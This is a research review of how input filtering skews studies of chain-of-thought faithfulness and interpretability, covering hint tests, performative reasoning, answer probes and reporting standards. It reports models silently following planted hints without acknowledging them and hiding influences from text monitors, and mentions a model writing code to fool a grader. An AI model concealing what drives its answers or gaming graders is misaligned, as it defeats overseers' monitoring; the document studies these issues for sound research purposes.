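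They did remove ambiguous questions from this test, because giving the same answer to both questions isn't evidence of unfaithful reasoning if that answer could reasonably be right for both. Improving this filter lowered the measured rates of unfaithful reasoning across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

The agreement filter comes from Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They trained a model to forget the content of one written step, then asked the question again without allowing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful. Because the test uses answers given without reasoning, it makes sense only for questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. But keeping only these questions removes the ones where writing out the steps changed the answer,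 which is where the text most obviously mattered. A low score on the remaining questions therefore wouldn't show that the model rarely uses its written reasoning.

### Who is left in a hint test

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, scored only cases in which the model switched to the answer suggested by a planted hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Excluding the other cases makes sense because there was no influence to acknowledge, but it means the percentages apply only to questions on which a hint changed the model's answer.

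In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and reported enough detail to show which runs counted. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. For the five hints that added text, only 10,276 of 29,880 runs (34%) counted.

The test counted a question only if the model switched from another answer to the hinted one. This probably excluded the questions on which the model was most sure of its answer. A model also got no credit for mentioning the professor's opinion, arguing against it and keeping its own answer. Every hint was wrong, so every scored answer was wrong too, and none would have passed a filter for correct answers.

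The hints also differ greatly in how many runs they contribute. Each had 5,976 runs.

| Hint | Share of runs counted | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 10.9% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 34.0% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 25.6% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 54.1% | 79.4% |

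Young reports an overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7%. But the two hints that models followed most often were also the ones they acknowledged most often, and those two hints make up 59% of the scored cases. If all five hints had equal weight, the rate would be 63.3%.

Acknowledgement rates can also mislead because they exclude runs where the model didn't switch to the hinted answer, and the share of such runs varies between models. Averaged over all six hints, MiniMax-M2.5 switched on 20.2% of runs and Qwen3.5-27B on 44.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints slightly more often than MiniMax-M2.5 (74.8% vs. 73.1%), but it switched about twice as often (41.2% of runs). It therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it on roughly 10% of all hinted runs, compared with about 5% for MiniMax. For someone worried about hidden influences, MiniMax did much better, despite its lower acknowledgement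 rate.

Some of the counted switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1–5% of the time because of randomness or small changes to the prompt. Their hints usually caused switches 10–30% of the time, so chance could account for a noticeable share of the switches with weak hints. When a switch happens by chance, the hint had no influence to report, but the test still marks the reasoning as unfaithful.

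The score also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026) compared three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. The classifiers' overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, more than the selection gap in any of the four arithmetic deployments.

Reasoning that omits the hint may still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. They also applied the unlearning test, so cases had to pass its agreement filter as well as the hint filter. For Llama-3-8B, with one dataset and one type of hint, this left no cases to score.

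### Whether the metrics measure faithfulness

Scoring every response removes the selection gap, but this is of limited use if the metric is poor. To check a metric, researchers need cases where they already know which reasoning is faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs, for example that the capital of France is Berlin or London. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only for the copy that believes Berlin is the capital, so a good metric should score it higher for that copy. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics, including several from Lanham and colleagues, and all of them often failed to beat chance. However, in the main experiments the explanations were synthetic and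 the false beliefs came from the prompt, so the results may not apply to reasoning that a model writes itself.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. They built tasks in which the output can show which intermediate computations the model must have performed. For instance, if a model gives the wrong answer that a hint suggested, that answer is strong evidence that the model used the hint.

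This approach also has to filter responses. According to Pan and Pan, the benchmark uses only those that are correct outright or that follow a wrong hint. It therefore leaves out ordinary mistakes, which may come from reasoning the model really did follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the related objection that such definitions of faithfulness are tied to particular tasks and may not generalise. This is a reason to be cautious about how widely the metrics fail, but failure where the truth is known still counts against a metric.

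*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one of which is more faithful according to a hint test. Another metric, which measured how much each model's answers shifted when its reasoning was removed, clearly distinguished the models but ranked them in the opposite order. That metric may well be wrong, but the hint test's ranking came only from hinted questions on which the answer had changed, so it could also be wrong for the questions this filter removed.

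## Whether written reasoning is for show depends on question difficulty

A model that already has its answer may still write several paragraphs as though it were working the answer out. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call such text performative. They found a lot of it on an easier set of questions but, for one of their two main models, almost none on a harder set, so leaving out either set would have changed the conclusion.

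### Finding out when a model has its answer

The two main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions mostly test recall and came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of an exam covering 57 subjects. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Both sets are multiple choice with four options.

Boppana and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried three ways of predicting the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

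- An attention probe read the model's activations up to that point. It pools activations from many positions, which turned out to be essential. Averaged over positions in R1's MMLU reasoning, it predicted the answer 88% of the time, compared with 32% for an ordinary probe that reads one position.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning early and made the model pick a letter at once.
- A text monitor (another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash) read only the written reasoning and named the answer it pointed to, or none if the text showed no preference.

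If the probe and forced answering succeed well before the monitor does, the model probably has an answer that isn't yet evident from its text. On MMLU, both were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later.

The performativity rate summarises this pattern. It compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise as the reasoning goes on:

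performativity rate = |average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% from the start of the text to the end, and the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%. With position running from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, and the rate is their difference, 0.40. A second version of the rate uses forced answering instead of the probe.

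| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answering vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures whether the gap between the two accuracies changes, not how large it is. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be zero. So R1's rate of 0.012 doesn't mean that its text reveals everything straight away, and Boppana and colleagues note that the probe and forced answering were still ahead of the monitor on GPQA-Diamond.

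### What one dataset would have suggested

A reader who saw only the MMLU results would conclude that both models' reasoning is largely for show. From GPQA-Diamond alone, they would conclude that R1's text keeps pace with its computation, and might rely on a text monitor. GPT-OSS would be harder to judge from GPQA-Diamond, since its rate on these hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones.

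Pooling the datasets wouldn't help much, because GPQA-Diamond would supply only 198 of the 5,478 questions. These hard questions would barely affect R1's combined rate, which would be about 0.40.

Each dataset also mixes questions on which R1's answer can be predicted from the start with questions on which it can't. R1's probe was at least 90% confident throughout on 215 of 522 MMLU questions, but not on the other 307. In one MMLU example from Boppana and colleagues, about Python, R1 first leaned towards the answer for Python 2 and switched when its text turned to Python 3. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering both failed to predict R1's eventual answer at the start on about 40% of questions. At least one of them predicted it on the other 60% or so, compared with 44% for two independent guesses.

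Early-stopping tests also suggest that some of the text on hard questions is unnecessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 80%, they cut half of the text on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On MMLU, a stricter threshold of 95% cut 68% of the text with the same loss of accuracy.

### Smaller models and excluded questions

A question that is easy for one model may be hard for another, so Boppana and colleagues also gave the MMLU questions to four smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At the start of the reasoning, the probe predicted the answer more accurately in larger models, although its accuracy was similar for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The gap between probe and monitor was also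 smaller for the smaller models, particularly early on.

This is useful evidence because the questions stay the same while their difficulty for the model changes. But the probes worked less well on the smaller models, which weakens it. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes at most layers failed to find the answer, and Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training. A poor probe narrows the gap even if the model's answer is already fixed.

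They excluded two groups of inputs. The first was 420 of the 5,700 MMLU questions, which earlier reviewers had marked as faulty. Excluding these can't explain the main result, because even if R1's rate on all 420 were zero, its MMLU rate would fall only from 0.417 to about 0.39.

The second exclusion was GPQA-Diamond for the four smaller models, which tended to give the same answer choice. This was sensible, because if a model nearly always picks C, a probe can predict its answer without any information from the reasoning. The exclusion doesn't affect the comparison between R1 and GPT-OSS, but it does limit the claim about difficulty. A model facing a hopeless question may guess at once and then write a justification, which would make its reasoning on the hardest questions performative too. The results therefore support the claim that reasoning is more genuine on harder questions only where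 the model has some chance of working out the answer.

Older evidence suggests that dependence on written reasoning doesn't steadily rise or fall with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues found that in a model family ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than other models did. Perhaps the smaller models couldn't make use of the reasoning and the larger ones didn't need it.

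### What happens when the easy questions go

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dropped the easy questions and reached a different view of what matters. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and GPQA-Diamond. They kept a chain of thought only if the model answered wrongly without it and the chain raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. In effect, they studied questions on which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one.

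They then looked for the sentence after which the model, if forced to answer, would give its final answer with high confidence. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its text, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. They concluded that the model family matters more than question difficulty.

This doesn't contradict the MMLU result, because the filter removes the questions a model can answer immediately, where Boppana and colleagues found most performative text. Without those questions, difficulty can make less of a difference. The filter also leaves each model with a different set of questions, which may explain some of the contrast between families. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the filter biases the sample towards problems where reasoning helps.

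Their result shows that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still continue long after the answer is settled. On competition problems, they altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's text. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered numbers after the decisive sentence, but in only 61% when they altered numbers before it and removed the later text.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked at each step whether the model internally favoured the correct answer and whether its text had already stated that answer. The average agreement between the two was 62% across nine models and seven benchmarks. Agreement seemed to depend more on the benchmark than on the model, and a test on four of the models found no significant difference between them.

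But that test compares averages over benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four of the nine models scored at least 89% and the other five at most 26%. A benchmark's effect therefore depends on which model is tested.

Li and colleagues also found that written reasoning improved accuracy most where agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation comes from ProsQA, a planning benchmark, so it isn't a general rule, but it is some evidence against the idea that reasoning is genuine whenever it is useful. A model that neither favours nor mentions the correct answer also counts as being in agreement, so failures on hard questions could raise the agreement score.

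### Hard questions that never finish

Limits on response length can unintentionally exclude hard questions. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on problems such as how to get to a car wash, where walking is the wrong answer because the car has to get there too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model settled on the wrong answer in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the condition, and reasoning seemed to help. But 31 of the 35 runs without a committed answer had reached the limit before finishing. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every run finished, the model settled on the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of runs, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

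Even a limit of 4,096 tokens can be far too short for hard questions. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 reached an answer within that limit on 670 of 1,000 MMLU-Redux questions but on only 15 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Keeping only the finished answers would have removed almost all the hard questions, and those left would probably have been the easiest of them.

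### Whether the probe reads a decision

Han and colleagues also question what an answer probe detects. Reasoning about several options involves naming them, and just before a model writes "B", its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe could detect that information, which could then be mistaken for evidence that the model had chosen B as its answer.

To separate the two, they trained one probe to predict the next option the model would mention and another to predict its final answer, using the same positions. They chose positions just before the model named a wrong option, when it hadn't yet named the right one. The task was a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers.

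| Model | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probe could barely read the final answer but could easily read the next mention. For Qwen, the final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A weak probe can't fully explain this, because the probe detected an artificial answer signal that Han and colleagues added at a tenth of full strength.

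This experiment is also selective, since it uses only correct answers in which the model named a wrong option first. For Qwen, that is 353 of about 1,026 correct answers. The model may well have computed the answer earlier in cases where it went straight to the right option.

Han and colleagues found a counterexample themselves. They tested Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions, including those it answered wrong, with a probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the option the model would mention next beat its baseline by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above baseline. On the 102 questions Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions.

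The two experiments differ in task, model, positions and probe. Han and colleagues tried to run a matched comparison, but the next-mention probes didn't train reliably on the puzzle, so nobody knows which difference reverses the result.

The objection seems unlikely to overturn the MMLU finding, because the final answer is readable at the very beginning, before the model has discussed any options, and forced answering, which uses no probe, gives much the same result. The objection is stronger against claims about exactly when the model decides. An answer that is readable early may also be only the one the model favours at that point and could still abandon, as R1 did on the Python question.

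### Hints that need working out

Difficulty matters in a similar way in hint tests. A model can copy a hint that gives the answer as "42" without mentioning it, but if the hint is an expression that equals 42, the model may have to work it out in its visible reasoning.

*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of hint on the same mathematics problems, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt attributed each hint to a professor and gave either the plain answer or an expression with two or four arithmetic operations. Another model judged whether the written reasoning referred to or used the hint. The table gives the share of responses judged to do so when the hint was correct.

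| Problems | Model | Plain answer | Two operations | Four operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition) | GPT-4o | 4.2% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| | Gemini | 0.0% | 78.1% | 75.7% |
| GSM-Hard (word problems) | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| | Gemini | 10.6% | 92.0% | 88.8% |
| MATH-500 (varied) | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15.5% |
| | Gemini | 2.2% | 87.0% | 86.3% |

Gemini almost never acknowledged a correct hint in tests with plain answers but usually did in tests with expressions, so a study that used only one type would have missed the difference.

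The rates cover all validly formatted responses, including those in which the hint made no difference, so they aren't comparable with rates that count only switched answers. Low rates for plain-answer hints could partly mean that the model ignored the hint. On AIME, however, these hints raised Gemini's accuracy from 68% to 94% and no response mentioned them, so at least about a quarter of the responses must have used the hint without saying so. Hints written as expressions, which Gemini did acknowledge, helped it much less, raising accuracy only to about 75%.

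Marioriyad and colleagues didn't check whether the expressions required written work. Gemini may be able to do two operations without writing out the steps, and going from two operations to four made little difference to its results. A simple control would be to ask for the value of each expression with no reasoning allowed. The scoring also favours expressions, because a model that writes out the sum has visibly used the hint even if it never mentions the professor. Seeing that the hint was used may be enough for monitoring.

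Gemini was also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong, presumably because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working. On GSM-Hard, it acknowledged plainly stated answers in 63% of responses when they were wrong, compared with 11% when they were right. Complexity made less difference for wrong hints, since Gemini acknowledged wrong two-operation hints in 89% of responses.

The framing of a plain hint also affects how often models mention it, but not always in the same direction. The models that Young tested acknowledged an unauthorised answer key more often than a professor's opinion. On logic problems, however, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned a correct answer only 1% to 2% of the time when it was labelled as restricted data, compared with 17% and 35% when it was attributed to a professor. The models and denominators differ between these results, so it is hard to tell why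 the direction changes.

### Difficulty, recall or format

MMLU and GPQA-Diamond both use four-option questions, so the format can't explain the contrast between them. Difficulty and recall are much harder to separate, because MMLU questions are easier and also depend more on remembered facts, and a larger model finds them easier partly because it remembers more. The contrast between plain and complex hints suggests that the need for calculation affects whether written reasoning is for show, even when the problem stays the same, but it doesn't separate difficulty from recall either.

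Harder questions don't always lead to more genuine reasoning. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) examined diffusion models, which can fill in the answer before the reasoning that precedes it on the page. The share of responses in which they did so rose from 36% to 92% as difficulty increased on one mathematics dataset, and from 5% to 41% as solutions needed more steps on another. These models work too differently from R1 to refute the MMLU result, but this comparison holds the dataset fixed, unlike the main one.

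Arithmetic problems can vary in difficulty while requiring little recall. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave two-, four- and six-digit sums to three training stages of Olmo-3 7B. The model from the last stage needed more text to finish with a correct answer on longer sums. But it often failed to stop on six-digit sums, and Dalton focused on responses that finished, so the hardest problems are again the most likely to be missing.

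A better design would vary difficulty and recall independently.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The capital of France | The capital of a little-known province |
| Calculation | A two-digit sum | A six-digit sum with many carries |

If performativity depends on difficulty, both easy groups should have high performativity rates and both hard groups low ones. If it depends on recall, the easy and hard recall groups should both have high rates. Asking every question with and without four answer options would test the effect of format.

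The study could measure difficulty by the number of digits in a question or by how rarely a fact appears in training data. If it instead used whether the model can answer without reasoning, easy questions would have early answers by definition, because forced answering at the start of the text measures almost the same thing. The study should also keep wrong and unfinished responses as separate groups, and train a next-mention probe alongside the answer probe.

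## What a study should report about the inputs it left out

Researchers who filter their data can show readers what difference the filters made. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, left out 71% of their test items for one model, then repeated their main analyses with those items restored. One of the two main results stayed the same and the other changed slightly.

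### Rerunning an analysis without its filters

One study examined whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict its behaviour. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 then looks for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find the cause.

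In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function named randomNum with parameters "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the function's output. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

Each investigation supplied up to four claims for the test. Each claim was that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words (an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder).

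They applied three filters to the claims:

- Another model rated how concrete the suspected cause was, from 1 to 4, and they kept ratings of 3 or 4. This removed vague causes, such as several story elements that together seem to make the model choose a certain name for a character.
- They ran each edit again from a written description and dropped those that no longer gave the same result.
- They dropped edits that changed more than one thing at once.

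These filters are reasonable, since nobody could be expected to predict an effect that disappears when the edit is reworded. But they could also have removed the claims that the tools helped with most.

The predictor's score is the probability that it rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 1,294 filtered claims for Gemma, it scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. On all 4,433 claims, scores were a few points lower but the tools still didn't help, so the three filters didn't cause the negative result.

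The other main result was less stable. The researchers trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and compared them with Opus 4.8. The table shows each trained model's lead over Opus on the same score.

| Trained model | Filtered claims (interval) | All claims (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 (−0.021 to 0.020) | 0.015 (0.002 to 0.027) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.013 (−0.009 to 0.035) | 0.033 (0.021 to 0.044) |

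The trained models were about level with Opus on the filtered claims and slightly ahead on all claims. The intervals for all claims are narrower partly because there are more claims, but the leads also grew. Most of the improvement came from claims with vague causes, on which Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822. The concreteness filter had removed these claims, where training helped most.

Even the 4,433 claims are highly selected. CHIVE started with 4,714 prompts for Gemma and ended with 1,408 investigations, because it kept only behaviours that seemed unexpected, occurred in at least 30% of responses and had a well-supported explanation. The claims also exclude edits with effects between 15 and 50 points. Those near the 30-point threshold are presumably the hardest to classify, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for all edits.

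In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic often uses these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Restoring the filtered claims can't show whether the tools help with that kind of behaviour.

The proportion of true claims can also affect the result. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, because it more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. These changes roughly cancel when half the claims are true. If only 20% were true, overall accuracy would rise from about 74% to 77%, and the tool would look useful. The main score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on that proportion.

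### Reporting each group of inputs separately

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers studying circuits divide the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly and use the same division for every circuit, circuit size and ablation. The researchers would then report correct agreement, error agreement and the difference between them, along with the number of prompts in each group, the dataset split and the ablation rule.

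They recommend doing this at several circuit sizes, because a gap between the two rates could be specific to one size. Their tests on MIB used ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, plus an empty circuit. They also recommend plotting the two rates separately, since a smaller gap isn't always an improvement.

For tasks with several possible answers, they also suggest reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer when the model is wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the circuit gives the same wrong answer on 40, a different wrong answer on 35 and the right answer on 25. Error agreement is 40%, but the circuit is wrong on 75%. It therefore captures something about when the model fails, even if it often makes a different mistake. A circuit that matched the same 40 errors but answered the other 60 correctly would have the same error agreement but would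 be much worse at predicting when the model fails.

More generally, Pan and Pan recommend that researchers testing written reasoning state which responses a score covers and include every response wherever they can measure the property of interest. If they can't, they should state the filter and the limits of the measurement, and report both the filtered and all-input estimates when both are available.

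Studies have to report this information for each analysis, because one paper may use several populations. In their review, Pan and Pan distinguish filters on training data, filters used to build a benchmark, and filters on the responses that count towards the score. For example, researchers may train a model only on correct answers but test it on unfiltered data. If the methods section includes only "we used correct answers", readers can't tell whether the test data was filtered too.

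### A short reporting form

A form with five entries could cover most of this: the starting pool, each exclusion and its count, the result with the exclusions applied, the result without them, and some examples of excluded inputs. The table shows the form filled in for the test of interpretability tools on Gemma.

| Entry | Gemma-3-27B in the CHIVE study |
|---|---|
| Starting pool | 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations |
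| Screening and verification | 1,408 investigations left, with no separate count for each reason |
| Choice of claims | 4,433 claims, out of a possible 5,632 at four per investigation |
| Vague causes, and balancing of true and false claims | 2,796 removed, 1,637 left |
| Edits that did not reproduce | 204 removed, 1,433 left |
| Edits that changed several things | 139 removed, 1,294 left |
| Result with exclusions | No tool improves prediction |
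| Result without the last three exclusions | No tool improves prediction; scores a few points lower |
| Example of an excluded input | A story's protagonist changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor rewording |

The completed form has some gaps, even though this study reports its exclusions unusually well. The largest removal combines the concreteness filter with balancing, so the table doesn't show how many claims were removed for being too vague. The study also gives no comparable final result for the prompts that never led to an investigation.

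The example is only an illustration, taken from the paper's description of unstable behaviour. A random sample of excluded claims would be better, because researchers tend to illustrate a filter with the cases that most clearly justify it. Karvonen and colleagues released the unfiltered data and the filter code, so anyone can draw such a sample. Pan and Pan released their totals but not the models' responses, so readers can recalculate the selection gap but can't check whether the answers marked wrong really were wrong.

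The form should also give separate results for the excluded inputs when there are enough of them, because removing only a few inputs can hardly change the overall result.

### When nobody has measured the excluded inputs

Sometimes researchers can count the excluded inputs but can't measure the property of interest on them. They can still put limits on the all-input estimate by assuming that either none or all of the excluded inputs show it. If k is the share of inputs they kept, and r is the share of those that show the property, then

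kr ≤ all-input estimate ≤ kr + (1 − k)

Suppose a study excludes 30% of its inputs and finds that the model uses a mechanism on 90% of the rest. The estimate for all inputs then ranges from 63% (0.7 × 0.9), if the model uses the mechanism on none of the excluded inputs, to 93%, if it uses it on all of them. These results support the claim that the model uses the mechanism on most inputs, but not that it does so on three quarters of them.

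The width of the range always equals the share of inputs excluded. Collecting more data with the same filter makes r more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

Pan and Pan measured compliance on every problem in their arithmetic test, so a range computed from only the solved problems can be compared with the true rate. GLM-5.3 solved 515 of the 1,000 original problems and complied on 299 of those. Without measurements on the other 485, the overall compliance rate could have been anywhere from 29.9% to 78.4%. That range contains the true rate of 50.7% but is too wide to be of much use, as will often be the case when a model makes many errors.

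The range narrows if we assume that the mechanism is no more common among the excluded inputs than among the included ones, because the all-input estimate then can't exceed the filtered one. The range in the first example becomes 63% to 90%, and the range for GLM-5.3 becomes 29.9% to 58.1%. This assumption is often plausible, but it needs some justification, since one of the docstring circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced the model's errors slightly more often than its successes.

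Another option is to give extra weight to the kept inputs that most resemble the excluded ones. Pan and Pan tried this by weighting GLM-5.3's correctly solved problems by their number of editable operations, but it removed only 23% to 34% of the selection gap. They knew most of the bias remained because they could compare the result with the all-input figure. Researchers who need this method usually don't have that figure, so they shouldn't present a reweighted estimate as though reweighting had corrected the bias.

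When possible, it is usually better to measure a random sample of the excluded inputs. Suppose a study starts with 1,000 inputs, excludes 300 and finds the mechanism on 630 of the other 700. The researchers then test a random 50 of the excluded inputs and find it on 20. The estimated rate across all 1,000 inputs is 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 79%. Without the sample, the rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

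These limits apply only to shares and other quantities with a known minimum and maximum. A logit difference has neither, so a few excluded prompts could in principle move its average by any amount. The calculation also makes no sense if the property doesn't exist on the excluded inputs, as with hints that had no effect on a model's answer. Researchers should report how many such inputs there were. If a template ruled out inputs in advance, the limits can't be calculated because k is unknown.

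### Broader reporting standards

Among the broader standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most specific rule on input selection, although it comes from outside interpretability. It sets out 28 criteria for how AI companies should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under one criterion, a company must report the number of items it used in a test. If it used only part of a longer test, it gets full credit only if it also gives the original number and explains how it chose the subset. Under another, the company should give an example item and say whether it is representative in difficulty and relevance.

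Interpretability researchers could adopt both rules with little change. But neither rule requires results on the omitted items, so a reader might learn that a company used 50 of 200 questions but not whether the other 150 would have changed the score. The standard also covers only how well an evaluation is reported, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a badly flawed evaluation could meet it.

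*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually develop guidelines from them. Its example guidelines include testing on a random portion of a dataset or all of it, reporting negative cases, and repeating an experiment with several prompt templates and datasets. These guidelines directly address input selection but don't specify what to count.

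In their worked example, auditors review an imagined study that uses activation patching to explain how a model recognises possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors read some of the prompts, reproduce the main results and discover that the study used a misleading metric. None of the nine steps involves checking which descriptions the study left out. Lan and colleagues themselves mention that symptoms can be atypical in women, diabetics and elderly people. If the study had dropped descriptions that the model got wrong, it could have lost many of these patients, and the auditors might not have noticed.

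In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, and list the identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. They also want papers to test or challenge these assumptions and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section for these assumptions. The ten include the original IOI study and the study of price comparisons in Alpaca.

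They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. This adds little evidence, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where such a section would hardly ever appear. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate other pathways, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. None of these is about excluded inputs, but their format could easily include one that is, such as "the model uses the same mechanism on prompts it answers wrongly". Researchers would then have to give evidence for this assumption or explain what follows if it is false.

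In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a finding about one model applies to another. He suggests comparing what components do, when they develop in training, where they are in the model, how they interact with other components, and how they are arranged in the space of weights or activations. He tested part of this on attention heads that look at the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. The heads appeared at similar points in training, but their positions in the model varied more.

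He points out that researchers rarely say which population of models their sample represents. The same is true of prompts, although his framework doesn't cover input selection and he mentions prompts only as a further source of variation. A study of one model on one template generalises both to other models and to other prompts, and evidence for one generalisation doesn't support the other. Finding the IOI circuit in ten more models would not show that it explains those models' errors.

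### Objections to reporting exclusions

Counting the excluded inputs takes almost no extra work, because the code that applies a filter can also count what it removes. Reporting results on those inputs can take more. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $3,300 in model fees on each set of investigations for their tests, but they applied the three filters afterwards, so restoring the claims required no new investigations, only about 3.4 times as many predictions. The extra work is harder to justify when people have to judge every response by hand, and in that case judging a random sample of the excluded inputs is a sensible compromise.

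A second objection is that a model may make too few errors to give a meaningful result. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks for this reason, one with seven errors and one with five. If a circuit reproduced five of seven errors, the 95% interval for its error agreement would run from about 29% to 96%. A study shouldn't draw conclusions from so uncertain a figure, but it should still report that the circuit reproduced five of seven errors. Readers can then see how little is known about the errors, and later researchers can combine the figure with other results.

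Researchers can also generate more prompts when a task uses templates. Producing 884 errors took 100,000 IOI prompts, but only the full model had to run on all of them. Detecting a selection gap also takes a large sample. In a pilot with 100 problems, Pan and Pan measured a gap of 8.8 points for GLM-5.3, with an interval from −1.5 to 19.1. They estimated needing about 400 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

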